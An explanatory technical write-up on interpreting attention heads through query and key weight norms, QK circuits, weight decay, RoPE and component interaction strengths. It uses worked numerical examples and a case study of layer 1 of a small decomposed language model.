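If six components of equal size each lie entirely in a different one of the layer's six heads, every component is fully concentrated, but the layer's norm is spread evenly. A layer's norm can also be concentrated when most of its components are not. For example, if one component with a norm of 10 lies entirely in L1H3, 20 components with a norm of 1 each are spread evenly over all six heads, and the read directions of all 21 are at right angles to each other, then L1H3 holds 86% of the layer's squared norm.

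Many components can also have their largest share in the same head without any of them being very concentrated. Suppose 40 components each have a share of 0.25 in L1H3 and 0.15 in each of the other heads. Each component has an effective number of 5.7, close to the chance value, even though all 40 have their largest share in L1H3.

One way to detect whether many components are concentrated in the same head is to count how many have their largest share in each head. If each of 40 components were equally likely to have its largest share in any head, the expected count per head would be about 6.7, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A count of 20 in one head would be hard to explain by chance. The calculation is only rough, because the components have to sum to one matrix and so are not independent. It also needs correcting if the head's whole block is unusually large.

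### Why squared component norms do not add up

The earlier case of two identical components already showed that squared component norms need not add up to the squared norm of a head's block. The difference comes from overlaps between components. Ignoring the small remainder, the block is Wʰ = Σ U_cʰV_cᵀ, and its squared norm is

‖Wʰ‖² = Σ_c ‖U_cʰ‖²‖V_c‖² + Σ_{c≠d} (U_cʰ · U_dʰ)(V_c · V_d)

The first sum contains the squared norms of the individual components. The second contains the cross terms and counts each pair of different components twice. A cross term is zero if the two components read orthogonal directions or if their slices in that head are orthogonal. It is positive if the components reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel.

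Cross terms can make a layer's norm uneven across heads even when each component's norm is split equally between them. Suppose a layer has two heads with two dimensions each, and two components whose read directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. Let their write directions be (3, 0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, −3, 0). Each component has a squared norm of 9 in each head, so the squared norms sum to 18 per head. In the first head, the two write directions point the same way, so the cross terms add 2 × 9 × 0.5 = 9, for a total of 27. In the second head, they point in opposite directions, so the cross terms subtract 9, which leaves 9. The first head therefore holds 75% of the layer's squared norm.

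VPD's read directions need not be at right angles to each other, so the cross terms can be nonzero, whereas the orthogonal read directions of a singular value decomposition would make every cross term zero.

We can still divide a head's squared norm exactly among the components. A component's contribution is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its piece and the head's whole block, which equals U_cʰᵀWʰV_c. The remainder's contribution is computed the same way, and all the contributions add up to ‖Wʰ‖². In the example above, each component contributes 13.5 in the first head and 4.5 in the second. A contribution can be negative, which means the component makes the head's norm smaller, so these figures can't always be read as percentages.

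### Query and key weights apart or multiplied

One can calculate shares for W_Q and W_K separately or for their product, the QK circuit. Separate shares show which heads have large query weights and which have large key weights, but they don't measure how well the two align. They also change if a head's query weights are multiplied by a number and its key weights are divided by the same number, even though the head's attention scores stay the same.

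One can find the product's norm without building the full 768-by-768 matrix. The squared norm of any matrix A is the trace of AᵀA, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries, and moving a matrix from the end of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged. Hence

‖W_QᵀW_K‖² = tr(W_KᵀW_QW_QᵀW_K) = tr[(W_QW_Qᵀ)(W_KW_Kᵀ)]

The two matrices in round brackets are 128 by 128. Since both are symmetric, the trace is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. In this model the shortcut needs about a third as many multiplications as forming the full product, and the saving grows with the width of the residual stream. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use the same small matrices to find the singular values of a head's QK circuit. The squares of those singular values add up to this trace.

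Suppose a head has two dimensions and W_QW_Qᵀ is diagonal with entries 16 and 1. If W_KW_Kᵀ is the same, the trace is 16 × 16 + 1 × 1 = 257 and the product's norm is about 16.0. If the entries of W_KW_Kᵀ are instead 1 and 16, the trace is 16 × 1 + 1 × 16 = 32 and the norm is about 5.7. The separate query and key norms are the same in both cases.

With RoPE, a rotation comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so the identity above gives the norm only at distance zero. Replacing W_K with the rotated key weights gives the norm at any other distance. If the two dimensions in the example form one of RoPE's pairs, a relative rotation of 90 degrees swaps them, and the mismatched head's norm rises from 5.7 to 16.0. A head with a small QK norm at distance zero can therefore still have a strong match further back.

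Comparisons between layers need more caution than comparisons within one. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that the norms of QK matrices vary from layer to layer, and that rewriting a model's weights in a simpler form substantially changes the ratio Elhage and colleagues use to measure composition. Shares within a layer do not depend on its overall scale, but other choices can still change them. For instance, one can multiply RMSNorm's gains into the query and key weights without changing the model's output. This changes V but not U, so a component's shares stay the same, but the share of a head's whole block may change.

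Concentration can also mean that a single head depends on a few directions. Yang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. They divide each singular value of the head's QK circuit by the sum of all of them, take the entropy of the results and raise e to that entropy. The formula is the same as for heads, but here it counts matching directions within one head. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on retrieving a passkey hidden in a long text, while restricting some heads to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. Retrieval collapsed when they restricted the heads with the lowest effective rank first, but changed little when they started with the highest. Doubling all of a head's weights leaves its effective rank unchanged, so they identified these heads without using the size of their norms.

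## What a large query or key norm does to attention

Effective rank doesn't depend on the size of a head's weights, but attention does. If all of a head's query and key weights double, every attention score becomes four times as large, and the softmax concentrates more attention on the tokens with the highest scores. But heads differ in more than size, so a head with larger norms than another doesn't necessarily have larger scores.

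### The limit that norms set

A matrix W cannot lengthen a vector by more than a factor of ‖W‖, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The attention score of a head therefore satisfies

|score| ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖x‖ ‖y‖ / √128

RoPE does not change lengths, so this limit holds at every distance. Apart from its gains, RMSNorm gives every token's vector a length of √768, or about 27.7, which makes the limit about 68 times the product of the two norms. If both norms were 0.1, every score would lie between −0.68 and 0.68, so no two scores could differ by more than 1.36. No token could then get more than e^1.36, or about 3.9, times as much attention as another.

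Large norms don't guarantee large scores. Training often starts with random entries in both matrices, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each norm is then about 6.3 and the limit on the score is about 2,700, but a typical score is only about 0.3 because random queries and keys rarely point in similar directions.

Similarly, a query component and a key component together contribute at most |V_Q·x| ‖U_Qʰ‖ ‖U_Kʰ‖ |V_K·y| to a head's score before the division by √128. If both slices have small norms, the pair can't have a large effect in that head. Large norms make a large effect possible but don't guarantee it.

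### Weight decay and the size of weights

Training with weight decay gives some reason to think that large weights are useful. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, an algorithm that adjusts each weight θ using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write each step in two parts:

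θ′ = θ − γ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second line is weight decay, with strength λ.

In the model of Bushnaq and colleagues, λ is 0.1 and the learning rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.00003 along a cosine curve. If decay works as in the formula above, a weight that never receives a gradient keeps about 19% of its starting size after 100,000 steps, and less than 4% of its starting squared size. Decay would therefore remove most, but not all, of the norm that training doesn't maintain.

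A weight's size does not measure how much it lowers the loss. With ordinary gradient descent and an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)θ² to the loss, a weight settles where λθ equals minus its gradient, so a weight with a stronger gradient ends up larger. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical magnitude, which largely cancels the gradient's strength, so the weight's size depends mainly on how consistent the gradient is.

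For example, suppose two weights have average gradients of −0.001 and −0.00001, each with random variation 100 times as large as the average. With weight decay λ = 0.1, the weights would settle at 0.01 and 0.0001 under ordinary gradient descent, but both would settle at about 0.1 under AdamW.

### The nuclear norm

Decay has a further effect on W_Q and W_K because attention uses only their product. In a head with one query weight and one key weight whose product is 4, half the sum of their squares is 8.5 if the weights are 4 and 1, but 4 if both are 2. An L2 penalty therefore favours the even split, and the smallest possible penalty depends only on the product.

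For matrices, the equivalent of the product's size is the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖_*, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, start from the known inequalities

‖W_QᵀW_K‖_* ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

Both inequalities become equalities when W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ. Each row of W_Q then has the same length as the corresponding row of W_K, and the dot products between rows also match. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this balance holds wherever the penalised loss has zero gradient. They also prove that the loss with an L2 penalty on the two matrices has the same local minima as the loss with a nuclear norm penalty on their product, if the product is limited to ranks the head allows.

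Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used this equivalence in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from Anthropic. They wanted to penalise the nuclear norm of attention matrices in a replacement layer, but penalised the squared norms of the factors instead because that took less compute.

A nuclear norm penalty can remove weak matching directions completely. Kobayashi and colleagues show this for a two-layer linear network with a squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the best unpenalised solution has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. If the network used one matrix instead of a product of two, the same penalty would divide every value by 1.5 and remove none of them.

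The balance between the query and key norms can develop long before training ends. Enlarging W_Q slightly and shrinking W_K by the same proportion leaves the model's output unchanged. Very small gradient steps on the unpenalised loss therefore change ‖W_Q‖² and ‖W_K‖² by equal amounts, which keeps their difference constant. Weight decay shrinks both squared norms in proportion to their size, so the difference falls exponentially towards zero. Kobayashi and colleagues prove this for the full matrix condition as well as for the squared norms.

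In a balanced head, the squared query norm and the squared key norm both equal the nuclear norm of the QK circuit. If every head in a layer is balanced, a head's query norm share is also its share of the layer's total nuclear norm. The share then describes the matrix that determines attention, which is a much better reason to use it than the upper limit on scores.

### What changes under AdamW

The exact cancellation behind the balance fails under AdamW because AdamW divides each entry's gradient by a different number. Kobayashi and colleagues prove a version of their result for training with momentum, noise and decoupled weight decay, but their proof doesn't cover this division.

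They also show that if AdamW converges to weights much smaller than 1/λ, it stops at a minimum of a loss with an L2 penalty of strength ελ. With the values they used for language models, ε = 10⁻⁸ and decay around 0.1, that strength is only about 10⁻⁹. Noisy training is unlikely to settle at such a point, so the experiments are more informative than this argument.

In one experiment, a two-layer attention-only transformer was trained with AdamW to recall which of 20 tokens had been paired with which. Its query and key matrices approached balance, and stronger weight decay made this happen faster. In Llama 2 7B, the plotted row norms of W_Q and W_K mostly matched, and the nuclear norm of each head almost equalled its upper limit.

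The evidence on whether weight decay lowers rank is mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In 125-million-parameter language models, this fraction was noticeably lower with a decay of 0.1 than with none. Han and colleagues repeated the test on a model with about 1 billion parameters and found that the QK matrices stayed close to full rank at 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved their rank, while the value-output matrices remained near full rank.

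A weight decay of 0.1 therefore doesn't ensure that a head has lost its weaker matching directions. Whether its query and key norms balance is a separate question, which one can check by comparing them.

### Rescaling the queries and keys

Without balance between W_Q and W_K, norm shares can be almost arbitrary. For example, six heads might have equal query norms and equal key norms. Multiplying one head's W_Q by 10 and dividing its W_K by 10 leaves every attention score unchanged. But its squared query norm becomes 100 times that of any other head, so its query share rises to 100/105, or 95%, and its key share falls to 0.01/5.01, or 0.2%.

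This example is one case of a larger symmetry. If G is any invertible 128-by-128 matrix, one can replace W_Q with GW_Q and W_K with (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The product becomes

(GW_Q)ᵀ(G⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀGᵀ(G⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K

Without RoPE, there are therefore 128², or 16,384, independent ways to alter a head's queries and keys with no effect on attention.

RoPE removes most of this freedom. The score now depends on W_QᵀR_τW_K, where τ is the distance between the two tokens and R_τ is the relative rotation. The replacement leaves scores unchanged at every distance only if Gᵀ commutes with R_τ. Because RoPE rotates each pair of dimensions at a different rate, G cannot mix pairs and can only rotate and rescale within each one. That leaves two free parameters for each of the 64 pairs, or 128 in total.

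Multiplying a head's whole W_Q by 10 is still allowed with RoPE, so the 95% example still applies. Each pair can even have its own scale. A head's queries could be 10 times longer in one pair and 10 times shorter in another, with the opposite changes in its keys.

RoPE also weakens the theory of balance, which assumes that the loss depends only on W_QᵀW_K. The argument about equal changes still holds for each pair, because scaling a pair's queries up and its keys down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Small gradient steps with decay therefore still equalise a head's total query and key norms. But they need not produce full matrix balance, so a balanced head's squared norm may exceed its nuclear norm.

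If a head's query share is far larger than its key share, the layer is probably not well balanced, and neither share is reliable on its own. The product of the head's query norm and key norm stays the same when the query weights are multiplied by a constant and the key weights are divided by it.

### Slices that do not line up

A query component and a key component can both have large slices in a head and still contribute nothing to its scores. In a head with four dimensions, a query slice of (5, 0, 0, 0) and a key slice of (0, 0, 5, 0) have a dot product of zero. Two slices of (1, 0, 0, 0) have a dot product of 1, although each is a fifth as long.

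With RoPE, it matters which dimensions the slices occupy. If the first two dimensions form one pair and the last two another, the long slices lie in different pairs, and no RoPE rotation can align them. If the key slice were (0, 5, 0, 0), both would lie in the first pair. They would contribute zero at zero relative rotation, but 25 or −25 after a quarter turn, depending on its direction.

For a pair p with slices of lengths a_p and b_p, the contribution at distance τ is a_p b_p cos(ω_pτ + φ_p), where ω_p is the pair's rotation rate and φ_p is the starting angle between the slices. The sum of a_p b_p over all pairs is an upper limit on the total contribution at any distance. The rescalings that RoPE permits don't change this sum, because if they lengthen a pair's query slice, they shorten its key slice by the same factor.

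Some alignment arises by chance. The cosine between two random directions in 128 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so two unrelated slices of length 5 would typically have a dot product of around 2 or −2, where the maximum is 25.

### Scores that cancel in the softmax

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the words in "The dog barked" have scores of 0, 2 and 1, adding 50 to each score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

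Without RoPE, a key component adds the same amount to all the scores that one query produces if V_K·y is the same for every token y. The component then has no effect on attention, however large its norm is.

With RoPE, the amount a component adds to each score can depend on distance. If it adds 50 for "The", 53 for "dog" and 50 for "barked" itself, the scores rise from 0, 2 and 1 to 50, 55 and 51, and "dog" now gets about 98% of the attention. Only the extra 3 for "dog", the previous token, changes the attention, because the 50 added to every score cancels in the softmax. Slowly rotating pairs of dimensions add almost the same amount at every distance in a short text, so a component whose weight lies mainly in those pairs can have a large norm and little effect.

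The largest key component in layer 1 is important on almost every token, and its main interaction depends strongly on distance. V_K·y may still vary from token to token, and if it does, that variation also affects attention.

A query component V_Q·x that is the same for every token x does not cancel in the same way, because it still gives higher scores to keys that match it than to keys that don't. For example, it could make a head attend to punctuation from every position.

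Because of the softmax, the effect of extra norm also depends on how far a token's score leads the others. When one token competes with 100 others that all have equal scores, a lead of 2 gives it 7% of the attention. Doubling the query weights doubles the lead to 4 and raises its attention to 35%. If the lead starts at 10, doubling the weights adds less than half a percentage point, because the token already has more than 99% of the attention.

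### Directions that the text does not use

A component has no effect on tokens for which V·x is zero, however large its norm. Weight decay shrinks weights on unused directions but, as calculated above, can leave them at about a fifth of their starting size.

This problem affects comparisons between whole heads. For example, one head might read only a first direction, with a weight of 10, and another only a second direction, with a weight of 5. If a token's vector measures 0.1 along the first direction and 2 along the second, the first head's query has length 1 and the second's has length 10, so the head with half the weight norm produces a query ten times as long.

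It does not affect a comparison of one component across heads. The component's head slices all share the same V, so V·x and ‖V‖ cancel from any ratio between the slices.

The other problems also affect a single component. Rescaling a head's queries by 10 multiplies the component's slice in that head by 10, so a component spread equally over six heads would appear to have 95% of its squared norm in one. Dividing the component's squared norm in each head by the squared norm of that head's whole query block removes the effect of a uniform rescaling, because both numbers grow by the same factor. It doesn't remove the effect of rescalings that differ between RoPE pairs.

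A long query vector may also have no matching key. The layer-1 verb component responds strongly to many verbs on which it has almost no causal importance, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to the lack of a suitable earlier token.

### Attention that moves nothing

Even a large change in attention has no effect if the head's OV circuit writes nothing, and little effect if it writes nearly the same vector for all the tokens involved.

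For example, if a head writes (3, 1) for one token and (3, 1.1) for another, attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give an output of (3, 1.09). Reversing the weights gives (3, 1.01). This moves 0.8 of the attention from one token to the other but changes the output by only 0.08.

Some evidence suggests that heads learn where to attend and what to copy together. Jermyn and colleagues trained a model to imitate an attention layer using units that learn both at once. They compared these units with ones learned from the residual stream alone and then moved by single attention heads. The jointly learned units looked somewhat cleaner, which they treat as weak evidence of a link. The purpose of large query and key weights may therefore be clear only from what the head writes.

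### Measures that survive rescaling

Several quantities avoid some of these problems, but none that comes from the query and key weights alone avoids them all.

| Quantity | Unchanged by rescaling | Reflects alignment | Excludes scores common to all keys | Uses the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query norm of a head | No | No | No | No |
| Norm or effective rank of the QK circuit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
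| Static interaction strength | Yes | Yes | No | Only for its sign |
| Data-dependent interaction strength | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change in attention weights when a component is removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yang and colleagues' main effective-rank formula leaves out RoPE, but they report that a version with RoPE ranks heads in almost the same order. Both versions describe a whole head, while the two interaction strengths that Bushnaq and colleagues define describe one query component and one key component within a head.

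### Data-dependent interaction strength

Replacing W_Q and W_K with their sums of components turns a head's score, before the division by √128 and apart from the small remainders, into a sum over pairs:

xᵀW_QᵀR_τW_K y = Σ_{c,d} (V_c·x) (U_cʰᵀ R_τ U_dʰ) (V_d·y)

The index c runs over the query components and d over the key components. Each term is the data-dependent interaction strength of one such pair (c, d), for attending token x and earlier token y. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the components, and the middle factor measures how well the components match in head h at distance τ.

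The score is the sum of the terms, so removing a pair's term and recalculating the attention weights shows what that pair contributed. Subtracting the average of a pair's terms over all the available keys leaves the part that softmax does not cancel.

### Static interaction strength

The static version replaces the two tokens with a standard input, so that it describes the weights:

S(c, d, τ, h) = (s_c ‖V_c‖ U_cʰ)ᵀ R_τ (s_d ‖V_d‖ U_dʰ)

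The lengths of the V vectors put all components on the same scale, as they do in a component's norm. Reversing the signs of both U and V leaves a component unchanged but reverses the sign of its slice. To resolve this ambiguity, Bushnaq and colleagues set s_c and s_d, each 1 or −1, to match the sign of the average V·x, or V·y for a key component, over tokens where the component is causally important. The measure uses no other information from text.

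Suppose a query component has a V of length 3 and a slice of (3, 4), and a key component has a V of length 2 and a slice of (1, 2), with both signs positive. At distance zero, the dot product of the slices is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, so the static strength is 3 × 2 × 11 = 66. At a distance where RoPE rotates the key slice to (−2, 1), the dot product is −2 and the strength is −12.

For two tokens with V_c·x = 2 and V_d·y = 1, the data-dependent strengths at these distances are 2 × 11 × 1 = 22 and 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4, so the same pair of components raises the score at one distance and lowers it at the other.

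A component's static strength is its contribution when the input has a value of 1 along each read direction, with the usual sign. The values for actual tokens can be much larger or smaller, and a component that responds to both positive and negative values of V·x can have the opposite effect on some tokens.

### Standardising within each head

To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the head's mean static strength μ_h and divide by its standard deviation σ_h:

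Z(c, d, τ, h) = (S(c, d, τ, h) − μ_h) / σ_h

Both are calculated over all pairs of components and all distances in the head. The stated reason is that each head has its own softmax, so differences in scale or average between heads are irrelevant.

Adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax output, but multiplying every score by 10 makes attention much sharper. Standardising the strengths hides this difference in scale. If one head has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and another has strengths of 10, 20 and 30, both have standardised strengths of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The standardised values show which pairs stand out within a head, but not which head has the stronger interactions. A pair that raises the score can also have a negative standardised value, as the pairs with strengths of 1 and 10 do here.

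Standardised strengths also depend on which components one includes. If a head has one strength of 10 and nine of zero, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the largest standardised strength is 3. With 99 zeros instead of nine, the largest standardised strength is about 9.9, although the strong pair is the same.

Testing whether a head with large norms also has strong interactions requires the unstandardised strengths, because standardising removes the difference in scale that the norms might explain.

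## Query and key components in layer 1 of a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues combined norms, interaction strengths and ablations to study layer 1 of their model. They examined attention to the previous token, attention to punctuation and other boundaries, and attention from verbs such as "is" back to "it" or "there".

The attention matrices in layer 1 have 386 alive components: 15 in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. The layer's other 462 alive components are in its feed-forward matrices. The 15 query components are very few compared with the 512 that VPD could have used. If only those 15 remained, each head's QK circuit would have a rank of at most 15, although its dimensions allow 128. Query and key components can form 15 × 48 = 720 pairs, and each pair has its own interaction strength in every head and at every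 distance.

Component names consist of a letter for the matrix and an arbitrary number, so q:316 is query component number 316. The paper describes these components of layer 1:

| Component | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| q:316 | Nearly every token |
| q:308 | Verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists" |
| q:149, q:497 | Tokens just after the first token of a text |
| k:329 | Nearly every token |
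| k:119 | Punctuation, brackets, newlines and some words such as "the" and "and" |
| k:218 | "it" |
| k:485 | "there", "here" and "it" |
| k:290 | Newlines and end-of-text markers |
| k:315, k:357, k:121 | The first few tokens of a text, with some exceptions |
| v:42 | Conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but" |
| v:178 | Words for position in time and, less often, space, such as "December" and "far" |
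| o:983 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

### The norm map

Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the norm of every query and key component in each of the six heads. They published the plot as an image without the underlying values, so anyone who wants exact norm shares has to calculate them from the released decomposition. They report that no query or key component lies exclusively in one head. The value and output components look similar.

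They take this as indirect evidence that many components work across heads, and say that confirming it requires understanding the computations.

Their statement covers components whose norms are distributed very differently across the heads. The norm of q:308 is largest in L1H3, second largest in L1H5 and negligible in the other four heads. The norms of q:316 and k:329 are both largest in L1H1 but are also substantial in other heads. Each of these two has the largest norm of any component in its matrix.

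Without numbers, L1H1's share of the norm can't be compared with 0.19, the largest share expected by chance. The location of the largest norms is more informative, because for both components it is the head with the strongest previous-token attention, L1H1. If each component were equally likely to have its largest norm in any head, independently of the other, the chance of both having it in L1H1 would be 1 in 36. But they may not be independent, because weight decay tends to balance a head's query and key norms. If both always had their largest norm in the same head, the chance would be 1 in 6.

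### Previous-token attention: q:316 and k:329

To find previous-token heads, the researchers averaged each head's attention to the preceding token, once on random tokens and once on ordinary text. L1H1 had the highest average in the layer, at around 60%.

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the responsible components, starting with the largest. The two largest, q:316 and k:329, are also the most often causally important, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The researchers say this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, one possible reason is that AdamW keeps weights large when their gradients are consistent, and weights used on nearly every token may be more likely to have consistent gradients.

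In L1H1 and other heads, the static interaction strength between q:316 and k:329 is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

It may seem odd that two components active on almost every token can single out the previous one. RoPE makes this possible. If V·x hardly varies from token to token for either component, their contribution to the score depends only on distance, and the cosines from RoPE's pairs of dimensions can all peak at distance 1. For example, suppose a head uses three pairs that rotate by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 radians per token, and each adds at most 1 to the score:

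| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 0.04 | −0.15 |

If nothing else affected the scores of these six tokens, the previous token would get 42% of the attention. In a second head whose query and key slices are both twice as long, each contribution is four times as large, and the previous token gets 84%. The second head has 80% of the two heads' combined squared norm and the first has 20%. The first head still gives the previous token half as much attention as the second does, so its share of the norm understates its involvement.

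### Ablating q:316

The researchers also removed query components and measured each head's average attention at each distance over a set of prompts. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing the other query components had no distinguishable effect on these averages.

This is good evidence that q:316 matters outside L1H1. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each uses only its own slice of the component. If removing q:316 changes the attention of another layer 1 head, the change must come from that head's slice, not from L1H1.

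Removing q:316 removes its interactions with all 48 key components, so this test doesn't show which one it works with. The researchers therefore subtracted only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

Both tests measure attention, not the model's predictions. The causal importances suggest that the predictions also depend on the two components, but the importances are estimates from the importance network. Removing q:316 from one head at a time would show how much the predictions depend on L1H1 compared with the other heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report this test.

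In a forum discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. A component as active as q:316 could therefore combine several functions, and some of its norm in L1H1 may serve functions other than previous-token attention.

### What the heads copy from the previous token

Several heads that attend to the previous token might all copy the same information, which would make the model more robust to noise, or each might copy something different. The researchers compared the heads' OV circuits to investigate which was the case.

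For each head they calculated a read matrix, W_OVᵀW_OV, which reflects the directions the head reads from the residual stream and how strongly it reads them. The write matrix, W_OVW_OVᵀ, does the same for the directions the head writes to. They measured the overlap between two such matrices A and B by their Frobenius cosine similarity:

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. For read and write matrices, the similarity is 0 if the two heads use directions at right angles and 1 if the matrices are the same apart from scale. For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, one head reads the first two equally strongly, and another reads the last two equally strongly. Their read matrices are diagonal, with diagonal entries (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the similarity is 1/2.

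Across the text, the model's vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the researchers weighted each direction by how much the vectors vary along it. In the example, if the vectors vary three times as much along the shared second dimension as along the other two, the diagonals become (1, 9, 0) and (0, 9, 1), and the similarity rises to 0.99. If they instead vary three times as much along the first and third dimensions as along the second, the similarity falls to 0.01.

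Random matrices also overlap somewhat. For unweighted matrices, the chance value of 0.143 comes from the formula

expected similarity ≈ d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128 / (768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.143

where d_head is the number of dimensions in a head and d_model is the width of the residual stream. No such formula exists for weighted matrices, so the researchers simulated that baseline.

The researchers left out L1H4, which has little to do with previous-token attention. Among the other five heads, read similarities were close to the baseline or slightly below it, and write similarities were close to it or slightly above. L1H0 and L1H2 had about as much read overlap with L1H1 as expected by chance, while the other two heads had much less. The researchers also compared the heads' OV matrices. These were about as similar as random matrices, except for those of L1H1 and L1H2, which were more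 alike even though the two heads write to quite different directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different pieces of information from the previous token. A single head can read only 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so several heads together can move more information than one could.

One reason to treat the small differences with caution is that the formula assumes a single random matrix per head, whereas an OV circuit is the product of two. The same kind of approximation for a product of two random matrices gives about 0.125. The simulated baseline also uses single matrices, so it may be slightly too high. If so, a read similarity just below it could be due to chance.

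The researchers wanted to use only text on which k:329 is causally important, but k:329 is causally important on almost all text. The comparison therefore covers everything the heads copy, including what they copy from tokens other than the previous one.

The similarities also don't show what information the heads move. In an example from layer 3, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One important path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next token, "lost". The query and key components on this path are active on almost every token, so the model seems to move this information through general previous-token attention rather than a rule specific to princesses.

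### Boundaries in the text: q:316 and k:119

The second behaviour involves the same query component, q:316, and a more selective key component, k:119. k:119 is active on full stops, commas, brackets, newlines, the dollar signs that enclose formulas, and some common words. It is causally important on 16% of tokens. Since q:316 is nearly always active, whether the pair contributes to an attention score depends mostly on whether the earlier token activates k:119.

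The strength of this interaction changes with distance in almost every head, and the preferred distance differs between heads:

| Head | Boundary tokens that it attends to |
|---|---|
| L1H0 | A few tokens back |
| L1H1 | The current token, if it is a boundary |
| L1H2 | Only very recent ones, and only mildly |
| L1H3 | A smaller set of boundary tokens, usually at short distances |
| L1H4 | Many tokens back |
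| L1H5 | A few tokens back |

Bushnaq and colleagues are least sure about L1H3. Their description of L1H1 seems to conflict with their statement elsewhere that the pair interacts most strongly at longer distances in several heads, including L1H1. Both could be true if the interaction strength in L1H1 has one peak at distance zero and another at a longer distance.

The norm map cannot show these differences, because norms don't depend on the angles between query and key slices. In the earlier example with three pairs, rotating the key slice within each pair could move the peak from distance 1 to distance 20 without changing any norm.

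The researchers plotted each head's full attention pattern on real text beside the pattern that this interaction alone would produce. On the prompts they examined, the interaction contributed significantly to most heads' attention to earlier full stops, commas and newlines. Only L1H4 seemed able to keep attending to these tokens at long distances. They suggest that in other heads, contributions from other pairs may outweigh this one.

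They did not remove k:119, or this interaction on its own. Removing q:316 disables the interaction, but they report the effect on attention to recent tokens, and most of that attention would disappear anyway without the previous-token interaction. The evidence for this behaviour is therefore observational.

To find out what the heads copy from boundary tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues identified the value components most likely to be causally important together with k:119. Seventeen are strongly associated with it. Most have labels related to punctuation or layout, such as opening brackets and quotes (v:531), closing brackets (v:612), commas and semicolons (v:299) and newlines and indentation (v:919). A few have broader labels, such as prepositions (v:340).

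Because k:119 is active on only some tokens, the researchers repeated the OV comparison on text where it is active. The heads again did not read from very similar directions, but they wrote to somewhat more similar directions than random matrices would.

They also list the five value components and five output components that align best with each head's OV circuit on this text. All six heads have two value components in common, v:984 for punctuation and symbols and v:346 for the difference between function words and content words. The heads therefore share some of their main inputs, although their read directions overlap little as a whole. L1H1 stands out in what it writes, because it shares none of its five output components with another head. Four of the other five heads share o:630, which is active on punctuation and symbols in technical text.

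The highest alignment score for a value component is 146 in L1H4 and 84 in the other heads. For output components, the highest scores are 833 in L1H4 and 433 elsewhere. These scores increase with the size of a head's OV circuit, so L1H4 probably has the largest OV weights in the layer on this text. The largest query and key components, however, have their largest norms in L1H1. A layer's largest attention effects and its largest outputs may therefore come from different heads.

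Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that later layers could use the boundary information to close brackets, continue a list in the right format or keep track of quotations. They did not trace how later layers use it.

### Verbs linked to "it" and "there": q:308, k:218 and k:485

The first two behaviours depend on a query component that is nearly always active. For the third, the researchers chose a more selective component, q:308. It responds to copula verbs such as "is", "seems", "looked", "remain" and "becomes", which link a subject to a description instead of expressing an action.

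q:308 has a large V·x on most of these verbs but is causally important on only some of them. It responds to the verb in "the challenge is enormous", for instance, without being important there. It is usually important when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it's hard to move on", and usually unimportant after "she", "he" or "they".

This pattern suggested that q:308 needs a matching key component at an earlier token. The static interaction strengths suggested two candidates, k:218 and k:485. Both interact with q:308 most strongly in L1H3, and also do so in L1H5.

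The first of these, k:218, is active on every instance of "it". The component is causally important both when "it" is a dummy subject, as in "It is raining", and when "it" refers to something, as in "It is mine", but more so for dummy subjects. On actual prompts, its interaction with q:308 is strongest in L1H3, small in L1H5 and almost absent in the other heads.

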